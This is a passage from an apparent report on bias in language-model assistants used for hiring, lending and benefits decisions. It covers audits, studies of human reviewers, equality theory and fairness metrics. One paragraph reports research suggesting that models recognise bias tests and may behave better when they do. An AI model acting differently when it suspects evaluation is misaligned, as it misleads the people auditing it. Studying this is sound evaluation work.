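System cards cover misuse in more detail. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and measured how often the model avoided helping. The rate was 94.67% when testers used the model directly, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model), and 99.53% with the instructions used on Anthropic's own website. A company that builds a screening tool on the model without those website instructions starts nearer the lower figure, although Anthropic normally adds other safeguards that it left out of these tests.

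Anthropic's ban on discriminatory practices would cover a request to build a tool that rejects applicants by caste or religion. It is less clear whether the tests include such requests. Anthropic's discussion of the results covers illegal drugs, disordered eating, violent extremism and influence operations, among other subjects, but doesn't mention discriminatory screening. The overall score can't show how a model handles these requests, because a model that failed every prompt in one of the 16 areas and none elsewhere would still score 93.75% if the areas had equal numbers of prompts.

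A separate score for discriminatory screening would be easy to add. Testers could ask for a CV filter that removes foreign surnames, or one that removes everyone who attended a women's college, and count how often the model builds it. They should include disguised requests, since a manager who wants to exclude mothers is more likely to ask for "uninterrupted commitment" than to say so. But disguised requests raise the same problem as the Polish speakers, because some employers use the same wording for an innocent reason.

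### Whether reviewers correct the assistant

Both companies rely on human reviewers to catch what their own tests miss. This works only if the reviewers notice biased recommendations and resist them.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 participants screen CVs of similar quality for 16 occupations. Names and affinity groups indicated whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was either neutral or biased towards one group. Participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time when the AI was biased. Some could still be influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

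Because the CVs were equal in quality, this result is cleaner and less alarming than it first looks. Someone who can't choose between two candidates loses nothing by following the AI's suggestion, and a professional recruiter might resist more strongly if the AI preferred a plainly worse applicant. But close calls are common in hiring, and a bias that affects only those decisions can still change who gets the jobs. In the experiment, each choice was easy to defend, and the discrimination was visible only in the totals.

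The form of the advice also seems to matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a risk of violence rather than recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

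Clinicians were influenced too, so requiring a qualified reviewer may not be enough. Based on the finding about flags, a benefits agency could have its assistant write "two payslips don't match" and leave out "recommend refusal". The evidence comes from one experiment about emergencies, so the agency should test the change on its own staff. Testing reviewers for unconscious associations may also help. Wilson and colleagues found that participants who took such a test before screening were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status.

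Reviewers who overrule a system can introduce their own bias, as the judges did in Green's account of pretrial risk scores, so more review does not necessarily make decisions fairer.

A simpler problem is the time that review takes. If the recruiter interviews only Claude's top twenty, she rejects the other 380 people on its advice, and Anthropic's policy requires meaningful review of rejections. Reviewing them would take nearly 32 hours at five minutes each, or 38 minutes at the six seconds that managers in the eye-tracking study spent on a CV. Anthropic sets no minimum review time, and a company under pressure to save money has a reason to stay close to six seconds.

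A patient reviewer could read all 400 files in the career-break example without finding a decision that looked wrong, so someone has to add up the decisions across files.

### Adding a duty to measure

Developers don't need to take over hiring decisions to address these problems. The present division of responsibility could stay, with a third duty added to the existing two. A deployer that uses an assistant for high-risk recommendations on more than, say, 1,000 people a year would compare selection rates for the groups on which it can lawfully collect data, keep the figures and investigate large gaps. The developer would never need to see an applicant's race. It would publish paired-test results on realistic CVs, loan files and benefit claims for each new model, so that deployers who found a gap could tell whether the model was a likely cause.

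Developers might object that they couldn't verify such figures, but they already require meaningful review, which they have the same trouble verifying. Deployers worry, more understandably, that someone could use the figures against them in court. A smaller employer would also need to pool its results with others, perhaps through the vendor of its screening software.

Fiss worried about losses that accumulate across jobs, credit and benefits. Pooling records within hiring would still miss them, because no single deployer has records of all three.

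## Whether the same disparity is equally harmful to every group

How an evaluator should interpret a single test also depends on the losses that people accumulate across jobs, credit and benefits. Suppose an assistant's shortlisting rate for applicants with one kind of name is five percentage points lower than for others with the same CV. A formal metric gives the same result whichever group is behind, but on an account of harm based on social hierarchy, the gap does more harm to people whom other employers and lenders also turn away.

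In most recent hiring tests, language models have favoured women and Black applicants, usually by small margins. But one large study found a penalty for disabled applicants, and in some mortgage tests models have disfavoured Black borrowers. The same results would usually count as harmful under both accounts if assistants simply copied human prejudice. Because the pattern is mixed, an evaluator has to decide whether these disparities are all the same kind of fault.

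### Whom the models favour in hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. They then asked each model whether to offer each candidate a phone screen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, said yes to candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast) to 3.0 points (Llama 3.1 8B), and four showed no significant gap.

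The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, though their earlier generation is a single model. The preference for women also appears outside American tests. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that four of five models gave women's names higher scores in a Japanese setting.

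In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) examined which stage of training produces these preferences. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text and then align it, which means training it further to follow human norms and preferences. The researchers compared 20 aligned models with nine that had only the first stage. For each of 177 US occupations, they generated CVs with known levels of skill, education and experience, and explicitly stated each candidate's race, sex and disability status. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates.

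Aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. In every 100 contests between equally qualified people, the woman would win about 53, the Black candidate 52 and the disabled candidate 48. The effects added up when a candidate belonged to more than one group, so a disabled white man would win about 43 of 100 contests against an equally qualified Black woman without a disability.

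In the ten models available in both unaligned and aligned versions, alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the starting effects were small. The advantage for women rose from under 3% to about 13%. The unaligned models were hardly even-handed, though, since qualifications had almost no effect on their decisions. Alignment made them far more responsive to skills and education as well as to race, sex and disability.

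Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that disability fares worse because it is neglected in the training data. In the safety data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, conversations advocating equal standing are 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. That fits the result, but the evidence comes from one family of models and doesn't show that adding such conversations would remove the penalty.

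### How the test changes the result

A model's bias can depend on details unrelated to the applicant. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real CVs for IT jobs, changing the names and telling the models not to discriminate. When the prompt gave no details about the employer, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page raised Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black applicants from 2 to 11 points and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

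The gaps in those three commercial models disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either characteristic.

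Some apparent disparities are only noise. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, gave models the same profile under six names, each suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In an early draft, they compared this gap with the difference between two runs of an identical file, got a ratio of about 2.4, and took it as evidence of substantial bias. They later proved that noise alone gives a ratio of about 2.25. Similarly, two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by about 4.1.

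The corrected analysis covers 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. Four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt showed a consistent difference between the names. All four were in hiring, two with Anthropic's Sonnet, one with its Fable and one with Llama 3.1 8B. Candidates with names suggesting white men scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

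Morla and colleagues recorded scores as well as yes-or-no decisions because an applicant can lose a few points and still pass. In three of the four cases, selection rates satisfied the four-fifths rule, so an evaluator who applied only that rule would have missed the difference in scores. In the fourth, Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. That ratio is based on only 24 profiles, so it justifies little beyond further testing.

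The newest models may be more even-handed. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used profiles from AgentFairBench and asked the models to rate, accept or rank applicants for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. Hiring ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance. Being listed first moved an applicant up by 0.11 places, an effect roughly equal to or larger than any demographic effect.

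Models may behave better when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request was for, the models described obvious name-swapping tests as checks for bias 89% of the time. They did so only 2% of the time for rankings that mixed stronger and weaker applicants, and those rankings showed no clear gap either. But Vohra and Ravikiran let models declare a tie, which the models always did when the CVs were identical, whereas Wang, Shen and Thaler made them choose. A recruiter with twenty interview places and thirty equally good applicants must also choose, so a slight preference hidden by ties could decide who gets an interview.

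### Mortgages

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in real US mortgage applications. They found similar patterns across eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, with more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. For GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points among applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 among those with low scores. Hispanic and older applicants also did worse, while men and women did about equally well.

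Differences in risk don't seem to justify this. In separate data on approved loans, Bowen and colleagues found that Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly in how often they fell behind on payments. An instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals, but Black applicants still received interest rates 0.14 percentage points higher, down from 0.35. An evaluator who looked only at approvals would miss this remaining difference, which costs about $420 in the first year on a $300,000 loan.

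Other tests found no such bias. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded Black or white, and Gemma 3 approved both groups equally often. Morla and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran also found no reliable gap in lending. Bowen and colleagues stated race outright in their main experiment, but they also found gaps when they used names, so the difference in method doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. The models they tested are also older.

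| Audit | Task | Models | Groups favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Hiring | GPT-3.5 Turbo | White applicants, men |
| Gao and colleagues | Hiring | 13 later models | Black applicants (9 models), women (10 of 12) |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | Hiring | 20 aligned models | Women (all 20), Black applicants (18), applicants without a disability (on average) |
| Karvonen and Marks | Hiring, realistic prompts | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models | Black applicants, women |
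| Morla and colleagues | Hiring | Sonnet, Fable, Llama 3.1 8B | Every group over white men, in 4 of 34 combinations |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending | Five models from 2026 | No clear preference |
| Bowen and colleagues | Mortgages | Eight models | White applicants over Black and Hispanic ones |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Mortgages | Gemma 3 12B | No preference by race |

### Penalties for a way of speaking

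Changing the name on an application leaves everything else the same, including how the applicant writes or speaks. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) collected 100 interview questions and prepared two answers to each with the same content, one confident and one with hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven fairly small models scored the confident answers 3.28 on average and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower.

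Kharchenko and colleagues chose hedging because research on job interviews suggests that women do it slightly more than men, at 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words against 20.3. Their benchmark compares answers full of hedges with answers that have none, which is a much larger difference, so it doesn't measure how much women lose. But a model could give a bonus to women's names and also mark down a style that women use slightly more often, and a paired test on names would detect only the bonus.

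### Two readings of the same numbers

Gao and colleagues conclude that a screener that systematically favours one group fails the requirement of equal treatment, whichever group it favours. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B's three-point preference for Black names is somewhat worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo's two-point preference for white names. The advantage for women is also the most serious disparity that Wang, Shen and Thaler found, and the disability penalty is the least serious.

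Someone concerned with hierarchy would rank these results almost in reverse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference adds to a disadvantage that Black applicants face from human employers, and the disability penalty matters more than its size suggests because disabled people face the same rejection elsewhere. Wang, Shen and Thaler cite a review of 169 field experiments in which employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled applicants, and women 4% more than men. Women's position in hiring therefore can't be inferred from their position in pay or unpaid care, and a preference for them at the interview stage is harder to defend as a correction than a preference for Black applicants.

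The readings lead to the same conclusion about the mortgage results of Bowen and colleagues, because applicants with the same finances received different offers and the worse offers went to a group that society already ranks low.

### The case for symmetry

A white man who misses an interview because an assistant preferred a Black woman with the same CV loses what she would have lost in the reverse case. Defenders of formal equality see the complaint as his own and don't think he should have to show how white men are doing in general for it to be taken seriously. He may also be poor or disabled. The disabled white man who wins only 43 of 100 contests is behind partly because of a disability penalty and partly because of preferences that someone might describe as remedies.

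The burden also falls arbitrarily. A firm with a long record of excluding Black applicants may use the same model as a firm that has always hired fairly, and the people disadvantaged by the preference are whoever happens to apply. The people who benefit may not be those who suffered discrimination. Researchers use names as a sign of race, but Morla and colleagues point out that names also suggest social class and differ in familiarity, so a model that responds to a name may be responding to race, class or familiarity.

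Preferences can stigmatise the people they favour. If employees learn that their company's software gives Black women an advantage, some may doubt a Black colleague who would have got the job anyway. Fredman treats freedom from stigma as one of the four aims of substantive equality, so her supporters also have reason to take this risk seriously.

The audits show the best reason not to rely on these preferences, which is that nobody controls them. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured appeared or disappeared when the prompt included a company description or asked the model to reason first. In under three years, OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black names, and then to showing no clear gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with one prompt meant to reduce bias, LLaMA 13B became up to three times as likely to hire women as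 men. A Black applicant favoured by a hiring model last year could be disadvantaged by a mortgage model this year.

### What symmetry leaves out

Supporters of substantive equality can accept that a white man has lost an interview and still deny that this disparity does the same damage as an equal one against a Black woman. Suppose a white man and a Black woman, equally qualified, apply for the same 1,000 jobs. Human recruiters invite him to interview for 250 of them and her for 170, 32% fewer. Then 200 of the employers switch to an AI assistant.

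| Assistant used by 200 employers | Calls to him | Calls to her | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human recruiters) | 250 | 170 | 80 |
| Treats both alike | 250 | 186 | 64 |
| Favours her by 8% | 250 | 190 | 60 |
| Favours him by 8% | 254 | 186 | 68 |

The last two assistants have preferences of the same size, so they get the same score on a formal metric, even though one narrows an existing gap and the other keeps it wider than it needs to be.

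The example supports preferences less than it first appears to. When the assistant favours her, the gap narrows by 20 calls, but equal treatment alone would have narrowed it by 16. The result also depends on how much human recruiters discriminate. Wang, Shen and Thaler mention a study of large US companies in which the racial gap was only about 9%, and with that figure the preference would account for nearly half of a much smaller improvement. If all 1,000 employers adopted the assistant that favours her, she would receive 270 calls and he would receive 250. Wang, Shen and Thaler warn about this kind of spread, because human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of firms while the preferences they measured appear in every developer's models.

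An accidental preference is also a poor remedy by the standards of substantive equality. Green would start by diagnosing what keeps a group behind, and no one did that before these preferences appeared. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that the advantage for women was greatest in highly paid occupations. The models also gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates an additional penalty when a CV contained no work experience. The help therefore goes disproportionately to people who already have good prospects, and people seeking a first job lose some of it.

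An unplanned preference for a disadvantaged group is a fault in the model, even though it may do some good. The evaluator should record which group lost and by how much, since an absolute gap of three points doesn't show which group lost, the fact that matters most to one side of this dispute. The developer should try to remove preferences in both directions. If it can't remove them all at once, it should start with those that add to an existing disadvantage, such as the disability penalty and any mortgage gap against Black borrowers.

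A deliberate remedy is different because someone can state its purpose, choose its size and end it when it has worked. The law may still forbid it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that using race and sex in a credit model could reduce the gap the audit measured, but that US law forbids this.

### Testing whether a model notices relevant differences

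An ideal assistant should sometimes consider group membership even when nobody has asked for a remedy, although both sides so far have assumed it would not. Suppose a clothing shop bans staff from wearing anything on their heads, and a manager asks an assistant whether the ban applies to one applicant's baseball cap and another's hijab. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so an assistant that treats the two alike gives bad advice.

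Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use a similar question in a benchmark in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They define difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently when the context calls for it. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as built on the idea that a fair model treats groups the same.

Their own suite contains eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer is to distinguish between two groups, and in the other half it is to treat them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as the law or which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four concern values, such as which of two stereotypes is more harmful or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

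The suite has two scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Suppose that, on the 1,000 questions where groups should be distinguished, a model picks the right group 600 times, the wrong group 100 times and "both the same" 300 times. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6. If it also wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the 1,000 questions where groups should be treated alike, its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. The second score is needed because a model that drew distinctions everywhere could do well on the first. If it picked the right group on all 1,000 questions where groups differ and singled out a group on all 1,000 where they don't, its difference awareness would be 1 but its contextual awareness only 0.5.

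Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructing models to avoid bias usually made their difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. For example, a model's answer about which sex was overrepresented in an occupation might change from women, which was correct, to neither after the model was instructed to be fair.

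Wang, Shen and Thaler observe that norms about race and sex centre on identical treatment, while disability law also requires employers to make adjustments. This difference may help explain why disability differs from race and sex in the hiring tests. Learning only to ignore group membership would not lead a model to suggest a different test format for a blind applicant. A defender of formal equality could also want models to make such suggestions, since they don't require favouring the blind applicant over anyone else.

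The value questions are more contentious. One set is about whether more should be done to increase the representation of Black or white Americans in an occupation, and the answer key gives credit for supporting more effort where Black Americans are underrepresented in a desirable job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "no additional effort" and lose marks for a considered opinion. Wang, Phan and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values in these sets, and they generally advise against averaging results across all eight sets. An evaluator of a hiring assistant could reasonably use only the legal questions.

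A newer paper, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), argues that models with low scores may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. The researchers had models first decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question. This method produced the best difference-awareness score in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and the four sets about values.

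The other results make it doubtful that the method reveals a hidden ability. Different treatment was correct for half the questions, but in the first step Llama 3 8B chose it at least 98.9% of the time in every set. A model that nearly always chooses different treatment will be right more often when it is needed, without being any better at distinguishing those cases from the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna chose different treatment for 97% of the questions on affirmative action and 11% of those on cultural appropriation.

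Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' first-step answers with the correct ones. In two of the four sets this hardly changed the final answers, and wrong first-step answers sometimes worked just as well. A low score on a single prompt and a high score after coaching are therefore both weak evidence of whether a model can recognise differences. A developer using such a test should try several wordings and publish the scores with and without coaching for each.

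### Evidence that could change minds

The dispute over whether the same disparity harms every group equally is partly factual. Researchers could follow equally qualified people after an assistant rejects them and record how long each takes to find a comparable job, and at what pay. If Black and white applicants recovered equally quickly, the claim that the same disparity harms one group more would lose much of its support in hiring. If Black applicants took twice as long, defenders of formal metrics would have good reason to accept that the harm is unequal. Some would still say the wrong is the same because they object to unequal treatment regardless of its consequences, and no follow-up study could refute that.

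Supporters of substantive equality should reconsider tolerating a preference if it mainly benefited people who were already doing well, or if favoured employees faced more suspicion and left sooner. They would also have to reconsider if most employers used similar assistants and Black applicants moved ahead in job offers and pay as well as interview calls. It would then be hard to say that a further hiring preference reduced a hierarchy in that labour market, even if Black borrowers were still paying more for their mortgages.

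## Whether subordination can be measured

Researchers could follow rejected applicants to find out how much a refusal harms people in different groups, but they couldn't observe subordination directly. They would have to infer from the number of refusals and the wages lost that a system helps keep a group in a low position, and that inference can be wrong even when the figures are correct.

### From a concept to a number

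Social scientists have the same difficulty measuring social class and political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies social scientists' methods to computer systems. It uses the term "construct" for something that researchers can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers often use income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, but income understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

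A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness in a statistical model one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a reliable measure can still be wrong, just as a ruler missing its first inch overstates every length by an inch.

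Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. For each aspect, the table lists a question about a measure of subordination in lending.

| Aspect of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do borrowers and loan officers find the results plausible? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the losses that matter and leave out unrelated differences? |
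| Convergent | Does it agree with other trusted evidence on how lenders treat the group? |
| Discriminant | Does it stay low for people who are unlucky but not subordinated? |
| Predictive | Do high scores predict related facts that went into no part of the measure, such as slower growth in savings? |
| Hypothesis | Are scores worse where earlier research has documented exclusion? |
| Consequential | What do lenders do once someone starts scoring them? |

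A simple gap in selection rates fails the discriminant test because it can be as large for people with surnames late in the alphabet as for a subordinated group.

Evaluators of AI systems often go straight from a vague concept to a test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend writing an explicit definition first. They distinguish the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word, from the systematized concept, which is the definition an evaluator adopts. The evaluator then develops instruments, such as surveys or scoring rules, and uses them to produce measurements. For one lender, the definition might be that a practice subordinates group B if it adds to the shortage of wealth that B's members already face. Borrowers and lawyers can dispute this definition without reading any code, and statisticians can debate the survey separately.

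Given this separation, two evaluators who share a definition and an instrument should get matching numbers, but better statistics will not resolve a disagreement between evaluators whose definitions differ. Jacobs and Wallach think this happened in the COMPAS dispute, where people who seemed to be arguing about mathematics disagreed about values.

### Whether a hierarchy exists, and whether a system worsens it

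An evaluator who says that an assistant subordinates disabled people makes two claims. The first is that disabled people rank low in the area of life where the assistant operates. Most of the evidence for this comes from outside the assistant: wages, wealth, field experiments on human employers, and records of abuse. Developers don't each have to collect this evidence themselves, but it has to concern the same area of life, because a group can be badly paid and still get interviews at a reasonable rate.

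The other claim, that the assistant makes things worse, requires a comparison with decisions made without it. Suppose caseworkers used to wrongly refuse 12% of eligible disabled claimants and 6% of other eligible claimants, and the rates with the assistant are 8% and 5%. The gap has fallen from six percentage points to three, but someone who saw only the new figures might blame the assistant for the gap that remains.

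Almost any system can look acceptable when compared with a bad past practice, so the evaluator should also compare it with the best available alternative. If the agency could reduce both rates to 5% by asking for missing documents before refusing anyone, the way it now uses the assistant preserves a gap it could close.

### Candidate measures

Seven measures try to get closer to subordination than a comparison of selection rates or error rates does.

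| Measure | Calculation | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional demographic disparity | Group's share of the refused, compared with its share of the approved, among people alike in chosen respects | Decisions, group labels, the chosen factors | Depends on the factors chosen |
| Cost-weighted harm | Number of people with each bad outcome × its average cost, added up by group | Follow-up of refused and approved people | Depends on the weights |
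| Effect on inequality | Share of the population affected × average of (change in chance of approval × effect of approval on inequality) | Outcomes, and an estimate of what approval causes | Hard to estimate cause and effect |
| Implied weights | Cost of approving someone ÷ her expected gain | The same, plus the cost of approval | Doesn't explain the pattern |
| Refused everywhere | Share refused by every system they meet, compared with the share expected by chance | Records linked across deployers | Need not follow group lines |
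| Stigma in reasons | Demeaning statements per 1,000 files, by group | The assistant's notes and trained annotators | Misses bias that the notes leave out |
| Errors left after appeal | Wrongful refusals × (1 − share who appeal × share of appeals that succeed) | Appeal records and a recheck of refusals | Needs errors that nobody reported |

### Disparity among similar people

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes conditional demographic disparity as a standard form of statistical evidence in Europe. Let D be a group's share of the people refused and A its share of the people approved. There is a disparity if D is greater than A. The evaluator then checks whether D<sub>R</sub> is still greater than A<sub>R</sub> among people who share some characteristic R.

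In the lending example, group B makes up 61% of the refused and 45% of the approved. But among the 1,400 applicants who would repay, B makes up 43% of both the refused and the approved, and among those who would not repay, 67% of both. The disparity disappears when the evaluator compares people with the same repayment outcome, which means that separation holds.

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, show why the choice of R matters. In data from six departments, women were 32% of the applicants admitted and 46% of those rejected. After adjustment for department, they were 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

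That clears the admissions staff of favouring men within departments, but it doesn't explain why the departments that attracted women had so few places per applicant, which could be a question about hierarchy. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* leaves the choice of conditions to courts and recommends reporting the size of a disparity instead of a pass or fail.

### What a refusal costs

The lender refuses 240 applicants from A and 380 from B, about 1.6 times as many. Suppose a follow-up survey finds that refused applicants from A usually get another affordable loan and lose $1,000 on average, while those from B more often turn to high-cost lenders and lose $2,000 on average. Total losses are then about 3.2 times as high for B as for A, although separation holds and the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

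Approval can also do harm, since 40 approved borrowers from A and 80 from B default. The table adds these defaults at an assumed cost of $4,000 to each borrower, then shows the results under different assumptions.

| Losses counted | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals, at $1,000 each | $240,000 | $380,000 | 1.6 |
| All refusals, at $1,000 in A and $2,000 in B | $240,000 | $760,000 | 3.2 |
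| The same, plus defaults at $4,000 each | $400,000 | $1,080,000 | 2.7 |
| The same, but with defaults at $8,000 in B | $400,000 | $1,400,000 | 3.5 |
| Refusals of people who would have repaid, at $1,000 each | $80,000 | $60,000 | 0.75 |
| The same people, at $1,000 in A and $2,000 in B | $80,000 | $120,000 | 1.5 |

If all refusals count, group B is harmed more than group A unless a refusal harms someone in B less than 63% as much as it harms someone in A, so the exact ratio hardly affects the result. If only refusals of people who would have repaid count, B is harmed more only when each refusal harms its members at least a third more than it harms members of A. The evaluator's most important decision is therefore whether to count refusing someone who would have defaulted as a harm. The lender can say that the refusal spared her a default, but she may have gone to a high-cost lender and defaulted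 there.

The lender also can't work out from a ratio what to change. Suppose it approves another 100 applicants from B, with the same mix of risks as the 380 it now refuses. About 16 would repay and 84 would default. The ratio of refusals would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. But at the costs above, B would save $200,000 on refusals and lose $336,000 through defaults. The change would help B only if a default cost less than about $2,400.

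Measuring harm in money can also hide the harm an evaluator is looking for. Jacobs and Wallach describe US hospitals that used predicted healthcare costs to choose patients for extra care. Black patients had had less access to treatment, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. A harm metric based on lost wages could repeat this mistake, so months without work would be a better unit. Measured in lost wages, a year without work after a rejection would count as 24% less harmful to the care coordinator, at $22 an hour, than to the warehouse supervisor, at $29, because her job is already underpaid.

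A weight can reflect a fact or a value judgment. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) uses the economists' term "welfare weight" for the value placed on an extra dollar for a given person. A survey can establish that a refusal costs people in B $2,000, but not that each of those dollars should count double because B is poorer. An evaluator who applied both adjustments would get a ratio of 6.3 and should publish the two steps separately.

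### Effects on inequality and power

Kasy and Abebe would have evaluators estimate what an algorithm does to inequality across a population, including people who never applied. Let Δw be the change in a person's chance of approval when a new system replaces an old one, and n the effect that approving her would have on the chosen measure of inequality. If a share α of the population goes through the system, the change in inequality is approximately

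α × average of (Δw × n).

Suppose a town has two groups, A and B, with 10,000 adults each, and average income is $8,000 higher in A. A lender's new assistant approves loans for 40 more people from B, and each loan raises the borrower's income by $5,000 a year. B's average income rises by $20, which closes 0.25% of the gap. Measuring the income gap has the merit of showing how little one lender can do about inequality between whole groups.

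The evaluator can't easily tell whether the loan caused the extra $5,000. To find out, they need to compare people who received loans with similar people who didn't, and the reason only some received loans must be unrelated to their prospects. A lender that approves the most promising applicants doesn't normally produce such data.

Kasy and Abebe tried their approach on the COMPAS data, with days in jail as the outcome. They started from a hypothetical policy that lowered Black defendants' scores by one point and raised white defendants' scores by one. Moving from that policy to the actual scores brought the tool closer to sufficiency, but the racial gap in average jail time rose from about 12 days to about 23. Perfect prediction fully satisfied their fairness measure and left the racial gap almost unchanged, but the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles of jail time for all defendants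 grew from 25 days to 60. The estimates depend on the strong assumption that scores were as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics. They still show that a fairness metric can improve while inequality grows between groups or within them.

One measure of power uses decisions to infer how much weight each person's gains receive. Suppose a public scheme spends $1,000 on each loan, and a loan would raise one applicant's income by $2,000 and another's by $5,000. Approving the first applicant and refusing the second makes sense only if an extra dollar for the first is worth more than 50 cents of public money and an extra dollar for the second is worth less than 20 cents. The decisions therefore imply that the second applicant's gains count for less than half as much as the first's.

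The implied weights come closer than a head count to MacKinnon's idea of a ranking. But a lender that cares only about profit would also appear to value its profitable customers most. The weights show whose interests prevail but not why, so the evaluator has to find out whether they follow a social hierarchy.

### People whom every system refuses

Losses that look small at each employer can be serious for someone who is judged the same way everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesizes that when systems share components, the same people will more often receive the same result. Suppose four employers each reject 42 of the same 100 applicants. If they all use one model with identical criteria, 42 people are rejected everywhere, compared with about three if the employers decide independently. The total number of rejections is the same, but one job offer is usually enough, so concentrating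 the rejections leaves far more people without any offer.

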